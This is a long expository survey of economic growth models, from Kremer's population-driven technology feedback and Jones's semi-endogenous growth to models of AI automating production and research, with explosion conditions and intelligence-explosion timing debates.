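A single world history can't show what would have happened with fewer people, so Kremer looked for regions that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. For more than eleven thousand years, people in these places had almost no contact with one another. If all the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

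By 1500, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas, where people had farms, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and by Kremer's account Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. If all rankings were equally likely, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that still had people, and 1 in 120 for all five.

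Kremer also used the equation to predict population density, choosing h/θ so that the prediction for the Old World was exactly right.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts almost no population growth in Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is more than six times too low. The fitted value of h/θ is also about six times the slope that Kremer found in the world data. With that value, the Old World's population of 407 million would have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite before 1600. World population was actually growing by about 0.25% a year in 1500. Kremer attributed part of the mismatch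 to differences in land quality and to underestimates of the population in 10,000 BC.

The ranking is therefore better evidence than the densities, but it covers only four or five places. Large landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could have helped their inhabitants regardless of the number of inventors. Tasmania is harder to explain that way, because its people lost skills they had once had, such as making bone tools, perhaps because small groups struggle to preserve what they know.

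### How falling fertility broke the loop

The simple model assumes that population catches up with technology at once. In reality there is a limit to how fast people can multiply, and Kremer showed that this eventually ends the acceleration of population. From the production function,

growth of income per person = growth of A − θ × growth of P

If θ is again one third, population growth of 0.3% a year keeps income per person flat when technology improves by 0.1% a year. When technology improves by 1% a year, population would have to grow by 3% a year to do the same. World population has never grown that fast, so income per person starts to rise.

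Once incomes are high enough, further gains bring fewer births instead of more. Kremer's explanations include longer education and higher wages, which mean that parents, especially women, give up more income when they spend time on children. The demographic transition is the shift from many births and deaths to few of both. It was barely visible in world totals when Kremer wrote, but at today's population of 8 billion, Kremer's slope would imply population growth of about 4% a year, roughly four times the actual rate.

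The economists Oded Galor and David Weil gave education a much larger role in the "unified growth theory" they published in 2000. They kept the idea that a larger population improves technology faster, but let parents choose between having more children and having fewer but better-educated ones. While technology changes slowly, schooling brings little benefit, so parents use any extra income to raise more children. Once technology changes quickly enough, schooling becomes more useful, and parents have fewer children and educate each one more. Educated people then speed up technology further, which makes education more valuable still.

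In Kremer's model, the Industrial Revolution is part of one long acceleration, whereas in Galor and Weil's it marks the start of a new feedback between education and technology. Roodman considers Galor and Weil's theory perhaps the most comprehensive of its kind because it can reproduce the Malthusian era, the Industrial Revolution and the fall in births. But they designed it to do so, and reproducing three known events with several adjustable relationships is weaker evidence than predicting something new. Kremer disliked an earlier group of theories, in which economies either stagnate or grow steadily, because they treat the ages that produced the wheel, the plough and the compass as stagnation. That criticism applies less to Galor and Weil's model, which has slow progress all along.

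The feedback from education weakens once most people spend many years in school. Average schooling in the United States rose from 4 years to 13 during the twentieth century and has since nearly levelled off (Jones 2022, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). Kremer's feedback has no such limit, and it stopped only because extra output no longer led to extra people.

### Romer's model and the missing acceleration

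People still invent things after births fall, and in rich countries many of them do it for a living. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, described an economy in which firms pay for research because a patent lets them charge more than it costs to make the new product. The patent stops competitors from selling the same product, but other inventors can still study the design and learn from it. An engineer today is therefore more productive than one with the same training a century ago. In Romer's model,

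growth of A = h R

where R is research effort, and h is now the contribution of each unit of that effort. Romer measured effort by researchers' education and training, so a large population alone doesn't guarantee growth.

In Romer's model, constant research effort makes technology grow at a constant rate forever. A government subsidy that doubled research effort would permanently double the growth rate. Both results depend on the assumption that each percentage improvement takes exactly the same effort, however advanced technology already is. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and defended it by saying that recent history showed no sign of research opportunities running out.

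*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) found strong evidence against the assumption in Romer's model that growth is proportional to the number of researchers. The number of scientists and engineers in research in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, so the model implies that growth should have increased about fivefold. But total factor productivity growth showed no upward trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan, where the number of researchers was also rising quickly.

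US output per person grew just as steadily. Jones drew a trend line through the figures for 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987, where it was above the actual level by no more than about 5%. Growth varies so much from year to year that the statistics can't rule out a rise in the growth rate of nearly two percentage points between the early period and the years after 1950. But even that rise would only have doubled the growth rate, far less than a fivefold increase.

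Counting researchers by country could mislead because ideas cross borders, but Jones pointed out that adding the four countries together doesn't help Romer's model, since research effort rose in all of them. Other economists tried to save the model by arguing that the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, so the number of researchers per product stays about the same. Jones reports in the 2022 review that studies of single products, such as computer chips and maize, also found that improvements take more and more research.

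### Steady growth from growing research

In a companion article, Jones (1995) kept most of Romer's model but dropped the assumption that ideas stay equally easy to find. Economists call the result a semi-endogenous growth model, because growth comes from research that people choose to do, while its long-run rate depends on things that policy is usually assumed not to change, such as population growth. The key equation is

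growth of A = h R A^(−β)

When β is 0, this is Romer's model. When β is above 0, every advance makes the next percentage improvement harder. With β = 3.1, close to what later studies estimate for the US economy as a whole, sustaining the same growth rate after technology doubles takes about 8.6 times as much research.

For growth to stay constant, R A^(−β) must stay constant, so R has to grow as fast as A^β. Since A^β grows β times as fast as A,

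growth of A = (growth of R) / β

If research effort grows by 4% a year and β is 3.1, technology grows by about 1.3% a year. Growth moves towards this rate by itself. If technology improves faster than that, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than research effort, and growth slows. If it improves more slowly, the opposite happens and growth speeds up.

Suppose the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then goes back to growing by 4% a year. Technology growth jumps from 1.3% to 2.6%, but about half of the increase is gone after ten years. Technology ends up 25% above its old path, but its growth returns to the old rate, which is called a level effect. In Romer's model, the same doubling would raise growth permanently.

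Research effort can't grow faster than the population forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher. In the long run, therefore, the growth rate of technology equals the population growth rate divided by β. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by only about 0.3% a year.

Growth has been much faster than that because other sources have added to it. In a rough breakdown, Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in US output per person since 1950 to population growth. The rising share of people in research adds 0.7 points, more education adds 0.5, better use of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined adds 0.3, and a larger share of people having jobs adds 0.2. The split between population and research is uncertain because Jones had to assume how strongly research raises income. Most of these other sources can't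 keep adding to growth forever, but the rising share of people in research could do so for a long time. According to Jones (2002), the share of US workers in research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, but only to a little over 0.75%.

Research effort has already started to grow more slowly in rich countries. In the OECD, the number of researchers grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8% a year from 2003 to 2018. With β = 3.1, this slowdown would eventually lower growth from about 1.3% to 0.9%. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but Jones notes that some Chinese research may be catching up with existing technology instead of advancing it.

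### Why growth could accelerate and then hold steady

The semi-endogenous equation can also describe the past. In a Malthusian economy, a 1% improvement in technology leads to 1/θ per cent more people, and therefore 1/θ per cent more inventors. It also makes the next 1% improvement β per cent harder. Growth accelerates if the first effect is larger, which means

1/θ > β

With θ at one third and β at 3.1, the two effects almost cancel, and growth hardly changes. It would then be hard to explain both ancient acceleration and modern research with the same β. However, farmers can also accumulate tools and livestock, which makes fixed land less of a constraint. In a version that includes such capital, Kremer uses a land share of 0.1. A 1% improvement then supports 10% more people, far more than the 3.1% needed to keep growth steady, so growth accelerates.

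Kremer tried to fit both the ancient and the modern record with one set of parameter values and got a β of 0.6. He assumed that modern research effort had grown by 1% a year, in line with population. But the number of researchers grew several times as fast, which is why later estimates of β are much higher.

After the demographic transition, better technology no longer automatically increases the number of inventors, so the left side of the condition drops to zero or below. Growth then depends on how fast research effort expands for other reasons. If research effort expands at a steady rate, growth can stay steady for a long time without any change in how people find ideas.

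Roodman's objection, that economists get steady growth only by assuming it, applies to both Romer's model and the semi-endogenous one. In Romer's model, research effort is constant, so growth is steady only if β is exactly 0. Growth would fade if β were slightly above 0 and explode if it were slightly below. The semi-endogenous model produces steady growth for any positive β, but only by assuming that population grows at a steady rate.

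Jones gives two reasons for taking population growth as given. It is a historical fact, and it is naturally exponential because people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Nothing similar makes ideas or education grow by a fixed percentage.

Roodman calls population growth a sensible candidate explanation for steady economic growth but doubts that it fits the record, because US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in output per person hardly changed. Jones could reply that Americans use ideas from all over the world, so US population growth matters less. But Jones's breakdown of US growth supports Roodman. If population growth supplied only 0.3 of the 2 percentage points, most of the steady growth came from temporary sources that happened to add up to about the same total each decade. The biological argument better explains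 why growth might be steady in the distant future than why it has been steady so far. It also assumes a constant rate of reproduction, which people have shown they can change.

### Growth with a shrinking population

Women must have slightly more than two children on average to keep a population constant. United Nations figures for 2015–2020 put the average at 1.7 in high-income countries and in China, and at 1.3 in Italy and Spain. *The End of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) examines what models based on ideas predict if low fertility causes the world's population to shrink.

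If population falls by 1% a year, all the work that future generations will ever do adds up to only a hundred years of work by today's population. With constant research productivity, that much effort produces a limited amount of progress, and less if each advance makes the next one harder. In the table, income per person in each economy initially grows at 1% a year, and all people count as potential inventors.

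| Population | Ideas stay equally easy to find (β = 0) | Ideas get harder to find (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | Growth rises without limit | Growth settles at 0.33% a year |
| Stays constant | Growth stays at 1% a year | Income keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
| Shrinks 1% a year | Income stops at 2.7 times today's level | Income stops at about 1.6 times today's level |

Jones calls the bottom row the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears. Under slightly different assumptions about how much researchers duplicate one another's work, income in the bottom right-hand case ends up about 90% above today's level instead of 60%. A difference of a fraction of a child per family might determine whether a population stays constant or shrinks, and the two cases lead to very different futures.

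The most doubtful part is the assumption that population decline continues indefinitely. Jones mentions that groups with high birth rates could become a larger share of the population. His example is ultra-Orthodox families in Israel, who have averaged more than seven children in recent decades. If such groups kept their birth rates, world population would eventually grow again.

The number of researchers could also rise for a long time while the population falls. Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among the world's more than 7 billion people, and women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016. As China, India and other countries grow richer, the number of researchers might increase threefold or even sevenfold. With Jones's preferred numbers, that would eventually raise income by 44% or 91%, respectively, and might add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth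 for a century. These are level effects, so if the population kept shrinking, they would delay stagnation but not prevent it.

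## Models in which machines take over production and research

If machines could do all the work people do, firms could use extra output to build more workers. Davidson argues that this could restart the old feedback between output and ideas, with AI systems in place of people. Whether growth then accelerates depends on how much of the work machines do, what they cost, and how fast ideas get harder to find.

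### Handing tasks to machines

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled inventions that save labour but require more capital. In the model, these inventions are profitable only in countries with high productivity, so only those countries adopt them, which widens the gap between rich and poor countries.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use a simplified version. Output requires many tasks. People do some of them, and machines do the rest:

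Y = A K^f L^(1−f)

This is the Cobb-Douglas function with the automated share of tasks, f, in place of α. Automating a task therefore raises the exponent on capital, which can be accumulated, and lowers the exponent on labour.

Suppose that the number of workers is constant and TFP grows at a rate g. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so output growth equals g plus f times output growth. Rearranging gives

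growth = g / (1 − f)

If total factor productivity grows by 1.3% a year, output per person grows by 2% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 2.6% when they do half, and 13% when they do nine tenths.

Firms have been automating since the Industrial Revolution, so the formula implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen steadily, but both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep f constant.

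Aghion and colleagues offer another explanation, in which the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1. Automated goods then become so cheap that their share of spending falls, while the tasks that still need people limit output. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at about 2% and capital's share at about a third, even as f approaches 100%. The simulation leaves out all other technical progress, such as better versions of existing machines. Still, it is a reason not to treat two centuries of steady growth during automation as evidence about an economy in which machines do everything.

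### When machines do every task

If f reaches 1, labour drops out and Y = AK. Doubling the number of machines now doubles output, because the new machines don't need people to operate them. A is the yearly output from each unit of capital. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, then

growth = sA − δ

If every $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year, an economy that invests 25% of its output adds $10 of new machines. If $5 worth of old machines wear out over the same year, capital and output both grow by 5% a year, even without new ideas. That is fast for a rich country, but only a sixth of the 30% annual growth that counts as explosive.

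For growth to reach 30%, new machines must equal 35% of the existing stock each year. This could happen if machines became 3.5 times as productive for their cost, raising A from 0.4 to 1.4. If machines did not improve, the economy would have to invest 87.5% of its output, leaving an eighth for people to consume. Investing half of output and making machines 1.75 times as productive would also be enough.

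Technical progress could eventually do the same. If A grows at a rate g, the formula becomes

growth = g + sA − δ

Since A keeps rising, so does the growth rate, and Aghion and colleagues class this as a Type I explosion. The acceleration can be slow, however. With A growing by 1.3% a year, growth in the example starts at 6.3% and takes more than ninety years to reach 30%, compared with about 22 years if A grew by 5% a year.

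Output in the United States is already about 0.4 times the capital stock, but people do much of the work. If machines replaced them, those machines would count as capital too, so A, the ratio of output to capital, would depend heavily on the price of an artificial worker.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000. That is the price of hardware that performs about 10^15 operations a second, their figure for the human brain, and it assumes that software could match the brain's efficiency. In their model, people invest in both AI workers and ordinary capital, and technology does not improve. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output invested. At $15,000 per worker, investing 20% of output is enough to reach that rate.

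This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is still plausible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. The 20% figure also ignores wear. If 30% of machines wear out each year, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the economy must invest 40%, as some East Asian countries have done. That figure seems fairer for AI workers, because their cost estimate assumes that a chip is used for three years. The cost estimate also leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial robot system can cost around $100,000. But they expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would make an AI worker sixteen times cheaper after a decade.

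Full automation might not require machines to get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek point out that ordinary technical progress raises wages, so a robot that costs too much today will eventually cost less than the worker it replaces. If machines that do all human work can be built at any fixed price, firms will eventually want to build them. This argument makes full automation likely in the long run, but not by any particular date.

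### Automating only production

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, even if people still did all the research. Machines could be imperfect substitutes for workers, as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) rose above 1. Production would then no longer require people, so output could grow through capital alone. Labour's share of income would fall towards zero, although wages could rise or fall.

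People might respond to higher returns by saving less. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people value future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating when A rises steadily.

Land and other natural resources are a more serious limit, because people can't make more of them by investing. Trammell and Korinek estimate that these resources receive no more than 5% of income. If their share were 5% in a Cobb-Douglas economy where machines do everything else, capital's share would be 95%, and long-run growth would be twenty times the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP). At 1.3% TFP growth, that is 26% a year, compared with about 2% when capital's share is a third.

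Growth would take a long time to reach that rate. If the economy has the same initial investment rate, output and wear as in the earlier example, growth starts at about 6% and takes roughly sixty years to reach 13%. Automating production would transform growth in this model, but it would not make growth explosive within a lifetime unless machines also became much cheaper or people invested much more.

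Consumption could also grow more slowly than the number of machines. Suppose machines can build more machines without human help, but making consumer goods still takes both people and machines, combined in a Cobb-Douglas production function with a capital share of one third. If the number of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by only 10%.

### Automating only research

Now suppose that people still make all the goods while machines do all the research. The semi-endogenous equation becomes

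growth of A = h K A^(−β)

where capital has replaced researchers. Because people make the goods, output is proportional to A, and so in the long run is the capital that the economy can afford. Putting A in place of K gives

growth of A ∝ A^(1−β)

A 1% improvement in technology lets the economy build 1% more research machines, but it makes the next improvement β% harder. If β is below 1, research speeds up with every advance, and Aghion and colleagues prove that output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is called a Type II explosion. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and the population is constant, growth slows toward zero.

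Estimates for the US economy as a whole put β at about 3. Allowing for ordinary capital in production raises the threshold from 1 to 1.5, still well below 3. This is the main reason Trammell and Korinek doubt that automating research alone would produce explosive growth. With a growing population, automating research would raise long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half.

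In the short run, however, research effort could grow enormously, even if β is 3. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Some of the added research effort would probably go into automating production, so the period in which machines do all the research but none of the production might be short.

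Trammell and Korinek also give reasons why β might be lower for machines. Human researchers exchange ideas slowly, whereas a large AI system might combine its work more efficiently. As research expands, employers have to hire less talented people, but they could run as many copies of the best AI researcher as they could afford. One estimate that corrects the human data for this decline in talent gives a β of about 1.7, still slightly above the threshold. Returns to research also look much better for computer chips and software than for the whole economy, so feedback within those industries could be stronger.

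Other theories are less favourable to acceleration. Some research has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the result of the last. If that limits how much extra researchers can help, technology growth has a ceiling however many researchers there are. Profits could also limit growth, because an inventor earns money only until somebody makes a better product. If new inventions arrive very quickly, each inventor has little reason to invest. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which machines speed up one stage of innovation, people lose the incentive to pay for the other stage, and overall growth falls.

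### Partial automation of both

When machines do part of the production and part of the research, the two loops reinforce each other. More capital produces more output and more ideas, and both lead to more capital. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the condition that Aghion and colleagues give for infinite output at a finite date is, for TFP,

f_R / (1 − f_G) > β

where f_R is the automated share of research and f_G is the automated share of goods production. The table applies it to two values of β.

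| Share of production that machines do | Share of research they must exceed if β = 1 | Share of research they must exceed if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67% | Impossible |
| 50% | 50% | Impossible |
| 70% | 30% | 90% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 30% |

In his annotated copy of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones acknowledges that one step of the published proof was wrong. Trammell has since supplied a correct proof, so the condition is still valid.

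Erdil and Besiroglu use a version of this condition in one of their main arguments for explosive growth. If the economy can expand research by investing output, a β of about 3.1 gives hyperbolic growth as long as the exponent on accumulable inputs in production is above 0.68. At that threshold, doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by only about 60%, compared with 100% under constant returns to scale. Davidson similarly finds that if land's share is 10% and everything else is accumulable, growth accelerates for any β below 10, and Davidson's pessimistic estimate of β is 4. Diminishing returns in research are therefore a strong objection to explosive growth from automating research alone, but a weak one if machines also take over production.

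The results in the table depend on σ being exactly 1, which allows cheap machine work to make up for scarce human work without limit. If σ is below 1, output can explode to infinity only if machines do every essential task. Whenever β is above 0, automating some research tasks once and then stopping raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

Automating a little more each year can raise growth for as long as the automation continues, because researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Suppose σ is 0.5, β is 3, and the population grows by 1% a year. If machines take over 0.5% of the remaining research tasks every year, long-run technology growth doubles from 0.33% to 0.67% a year, which is still far from explosive growth.

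### A very large level effect

Explosive growth, in the sense of 30% a year, doesn't require full automation, because a one-time increase in the level of output can be large enough if it happens quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that machines can do 90% of tasks in practically unlimited amounts, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. People move to the remaining 10% of tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. The abundance of everything else raises output by another factor of ten, so output rises a hundredfold in total.

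How much output can grow depends heavily on whether workers can move between tasks. In the first section's example, which had two equally important tasks and the same σ, output could never double because the amount of work on the scarce task stayed fixed. If everyone could move to that task, output could quadruple.

A hundredfold rise over 10 years is growth of 58% a year. The same rise is just above 30% a year over 17 years, and less than 10% a year over 50 years. The argument therefore holds only if automation is rapid as well as extensive.

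The argument from partial automation also depends on far more machine work than the world can currently supply. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all existing computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the United States has in its workforce. If automation only increased the work done on each task tenfold, output couldn't rise more than tenfold even if machines did everything. They also have no good evidence that the share of tasks left to people would be as low as 10%. They consider this argument weaker than those based on increasing returns and a fast-growing AI workforce, but it is the only one of the three that still works if people remain essential.

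### How likely is it?

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. This is the product of a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. An appendix gives a higher figure of about 30%, which is compatible with the first because "more than 10%" is only a minimum.

Estimates of the chance that AI arrives in time relied on forecasts that varied widely. AI researchers put the chance of full automation by 2080 at about 30% or 60%, depending on the wording of the survey question. One of Davidson's colleagues estimated a chance of about 70% for human-level AI by the same date, while Davidson's own comparison with earlier technologies gave about 15%. All these forecasts date from 2021 or earlier. Someone who is now sure that such AI will arrive well before 2100 would still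 have to judge whether explosive growth would follow. Davidson put the chance of that at more than one in three.

That judgement rests partly on growth theory. Davidson gave about 75% weight to semi-endogenous models as the explanation of recent growth, and these models produce explosive growth once machines can replace people. Davidson also argued that growth has increased greatly in the past for reasons that economists still dispute, so someone who distrusts all the theories can't rule out another increase. But this argument had little effect by itself, because Davidson gave explosive growth only a 2% chance if AI that could replace workers never arrived.

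Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, after considering nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. All three arguments for explosive growth require AI that can replace people across most of the economy at a reasonable cost. If that assumption is wrong, all three fail, so they add less confidence than three independent arguments would. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against high confidence because economists have tested these models only in economies where people do much of the work.

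## Feedback between AI research, chips and output

The models in the previous section treat research as a single activity with a single β. But progress in AI depends on at least two kinds of research, into software and into chips, and ideas may get harder to find much more quickly in one than in the other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a semi-endogenous model in which several research sectors speed each other up. It defines growth as "explosive" if its rate keeps rising, which is a different test from growth of 30% a year.

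### Two loops

The amount of work AI systems can do depends on how much computation the software needs for a given task, how much computation a dollar's worth of chips provides, and how much is spent on chips. If the software needs half as much computation, chips provide twice as much per dollar, and spending doubles, AI systems can do eight times as much work.

In the technological feedback loop, AI research and chips improve each other. Better software lets the same chips support more research, including on chip design. Better chips can then run more AI researchers, which improve the software again.

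In the economic loop, AI labour raises output, and a richer economy can buy more chips and pay for more research. This can also happen inside one company. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an AI developer whose products improve can afford more chips long before the effect is visible in national output.

### The explosion condition

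The general condition for explosive growth uses a grid of numbers, with a row and a column for each stock that can accumulate. Each number gives the percentage by which yearly additions to one stock rise when another stock rises by 1%. Growth is explosive if the grid's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly all the feedback loops together amplify a small increase, is greater than 1.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that the number of people is constant, that each sector combines human and AI labour in a Cobb-Douglas function, and that ordinary capital has an exponent of one third in production. The condition then becomes

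f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_G + 1.5 f_A/β_A > 1

where f is the automated share of labour's tasks in software research (S), hardware research (H), goods production (G) and general research (A).

Each term measures one route by which a 1% rise in AI labour leads to more AI labour. Effort in software research rises by f_S per cent, which eventually improves software by f_S/β_S per cent. The second term measures the same effect for chips. AI workers in goods production raise output, and so spending on chips, by f_G per cent. General research raises total factor productivity by f_A/β_A per cent, and the ordinary capital that people then accumulate multiplies the gain in output by 1.5. If the four terms add up to more than 1, every increase in AI labour eventually causes a larger one.

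Davidson and colleagues use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, based on how much research past progress has required. Once software has become twice as good, improving it at the same rate takes twice as much research, while the same doubling for chips requires only 15% more. The table shows how much automation would bring the total to exactly 1.

| Where AI does part of the work | Automated share needed | Software term | Hardware term | Production term | General research term |
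|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | about 13% | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Software research only | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Automating all software research and nothing else is a borderline case, in which growth would be exponential. The low thresholds in the other rows come mostly from the small β for chips. If that β were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automating hardware research alone would rise from 20% to 50%, and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to about 22%.

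The 20% threshold is reached when AI labour accounts for a fifth of the cost of hardware research. Chip designers have used software for much of the layout and checking for decades, but that doesn't necessarily mean the threshold has been passed. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the automated ones take a shrinking share of the cost, so far more than 20% of tasks can be automated without any explosion. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

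The condition also doesn't determine how soon faster growth would become noticeable. An economy just above the threshold would accelerate, but perhaps so slowly that nobody would notice for generations.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, to estimate when their equations would reach infinity. With all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, this happened within six years.

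In the simple version of the condition, software research contributes exactly 1. The 5% automation adds 0.25 through hardware, 0.05 through production and 0.02 through general research, for a total of 1.32. Most of the margin above the threshold of 1 comes from the small amount of automation in chip research. The result is also sensitive to β for software. If β were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would be 0.99 and growth would not be explosive.

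The date is so close partly because AI is already improving quickly. Roodman's projection started from an economy growing by a few per cent a year, whereas by one common estimate, the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls by two thirds every year.

The simulation starts with AI that can do all software research, which is the hardest part to achieve, and doesn't predict when such AI will exist. The equations reach infinity only if each improvement also immediately speeds up the search for the next one, and neither software nor chips approach a physical limit.

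### The time each round takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of this feedback should include delays. AI systems improve in steps, because designing, training and testing each new one takes time. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If it is never shorter than six months, at most twelve generations fit into six years, and twelve finite improvements can't add up to infinity, however large they are.

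A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Halving it every round is enough, as with the doublings in the first section's hyperbolic example. If the rounds take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the generation time shrinks too slowly and the total grows without limit.

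Ord doubts that generation times can shrink like that. An AI system might rewrite the program that manages its own work in seconds, but better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. This is a problem for Davidson and colleagues' low thresholds, because the feedback through chips is the strongest in their model and probably the slowest.

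The objection is much weaker against explosive growth defined as 30% a year. Even with a fixed generation time, growth can outpace every exponential if each round brings a sufficiently larger gain than the last. Growth could also settle at a constant but very high rate. If each loop took a month and made AI 10% more efficient, AI's efficiency would more than triple every year. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as machines take over research, continue for a while at a fast exponential rate, and then level off.

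Ord also notes that Davidson and colleagues measure AI progress by computational efficiency, so their model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Ord considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI could also use some of its research to become more intelligent.

### More AI researchers or better ones

If AI labour is a single quantity, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

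Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on the tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else back. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. For software progress to keep accelerating, both of these conditions must hold:

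growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

rate at which the human-only share shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort] > 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61.

For the first condition, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their continuous growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

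The second is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing how far AI has automated each one. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured for leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold.

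The 60% figure looks too optimistic. At that rate, ten doublings would leave people about 0.01% of the work. According to Ord, METR's tasks take a person 16 hours at most, so the estimate extrapolates from short tasks to projects that last months. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates 30% of the remaining work, and ten doublings would leave about 3%.

Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, but Tadepalli says this isn't a probability, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws, and it is also what researchers know least about. Tadepalli's four sources put its growth between 1.1-fold and 3.2-fold a year. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with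 the fastest.

The biggest omission is the computing power researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli counts only staff as past research effort. Cunningham and colleagues also include experiments, and assume total effort has roughly tripled each year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth by that figure gives 0.84 instead of 1.07, so the first condition fails. If past progress depended on ever larger experiments, a growing number of AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might achieve much less than one would predict from staff numbers alone.

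### Whether the software loop sustains itself yet

Both of these models depend on numbers that AI companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues try to use as few of these numbers as possible. They ask how much an improvement in today's AI models improves the next ones, holding computing power and human labour fixed.

One analysis measures AI models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling the computing power used to train a model adds about 4.5 points, and the analysis assumes that doubling the efficiency of the training method does the same. It also estimates that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort eventually brings a 1% increase in efficiency. With these numbers, a one-point improvement in a model leads to another only if it makes research about 15% more productive.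 If the productivity gain is smaller, each round of progress is smaller than the one before.

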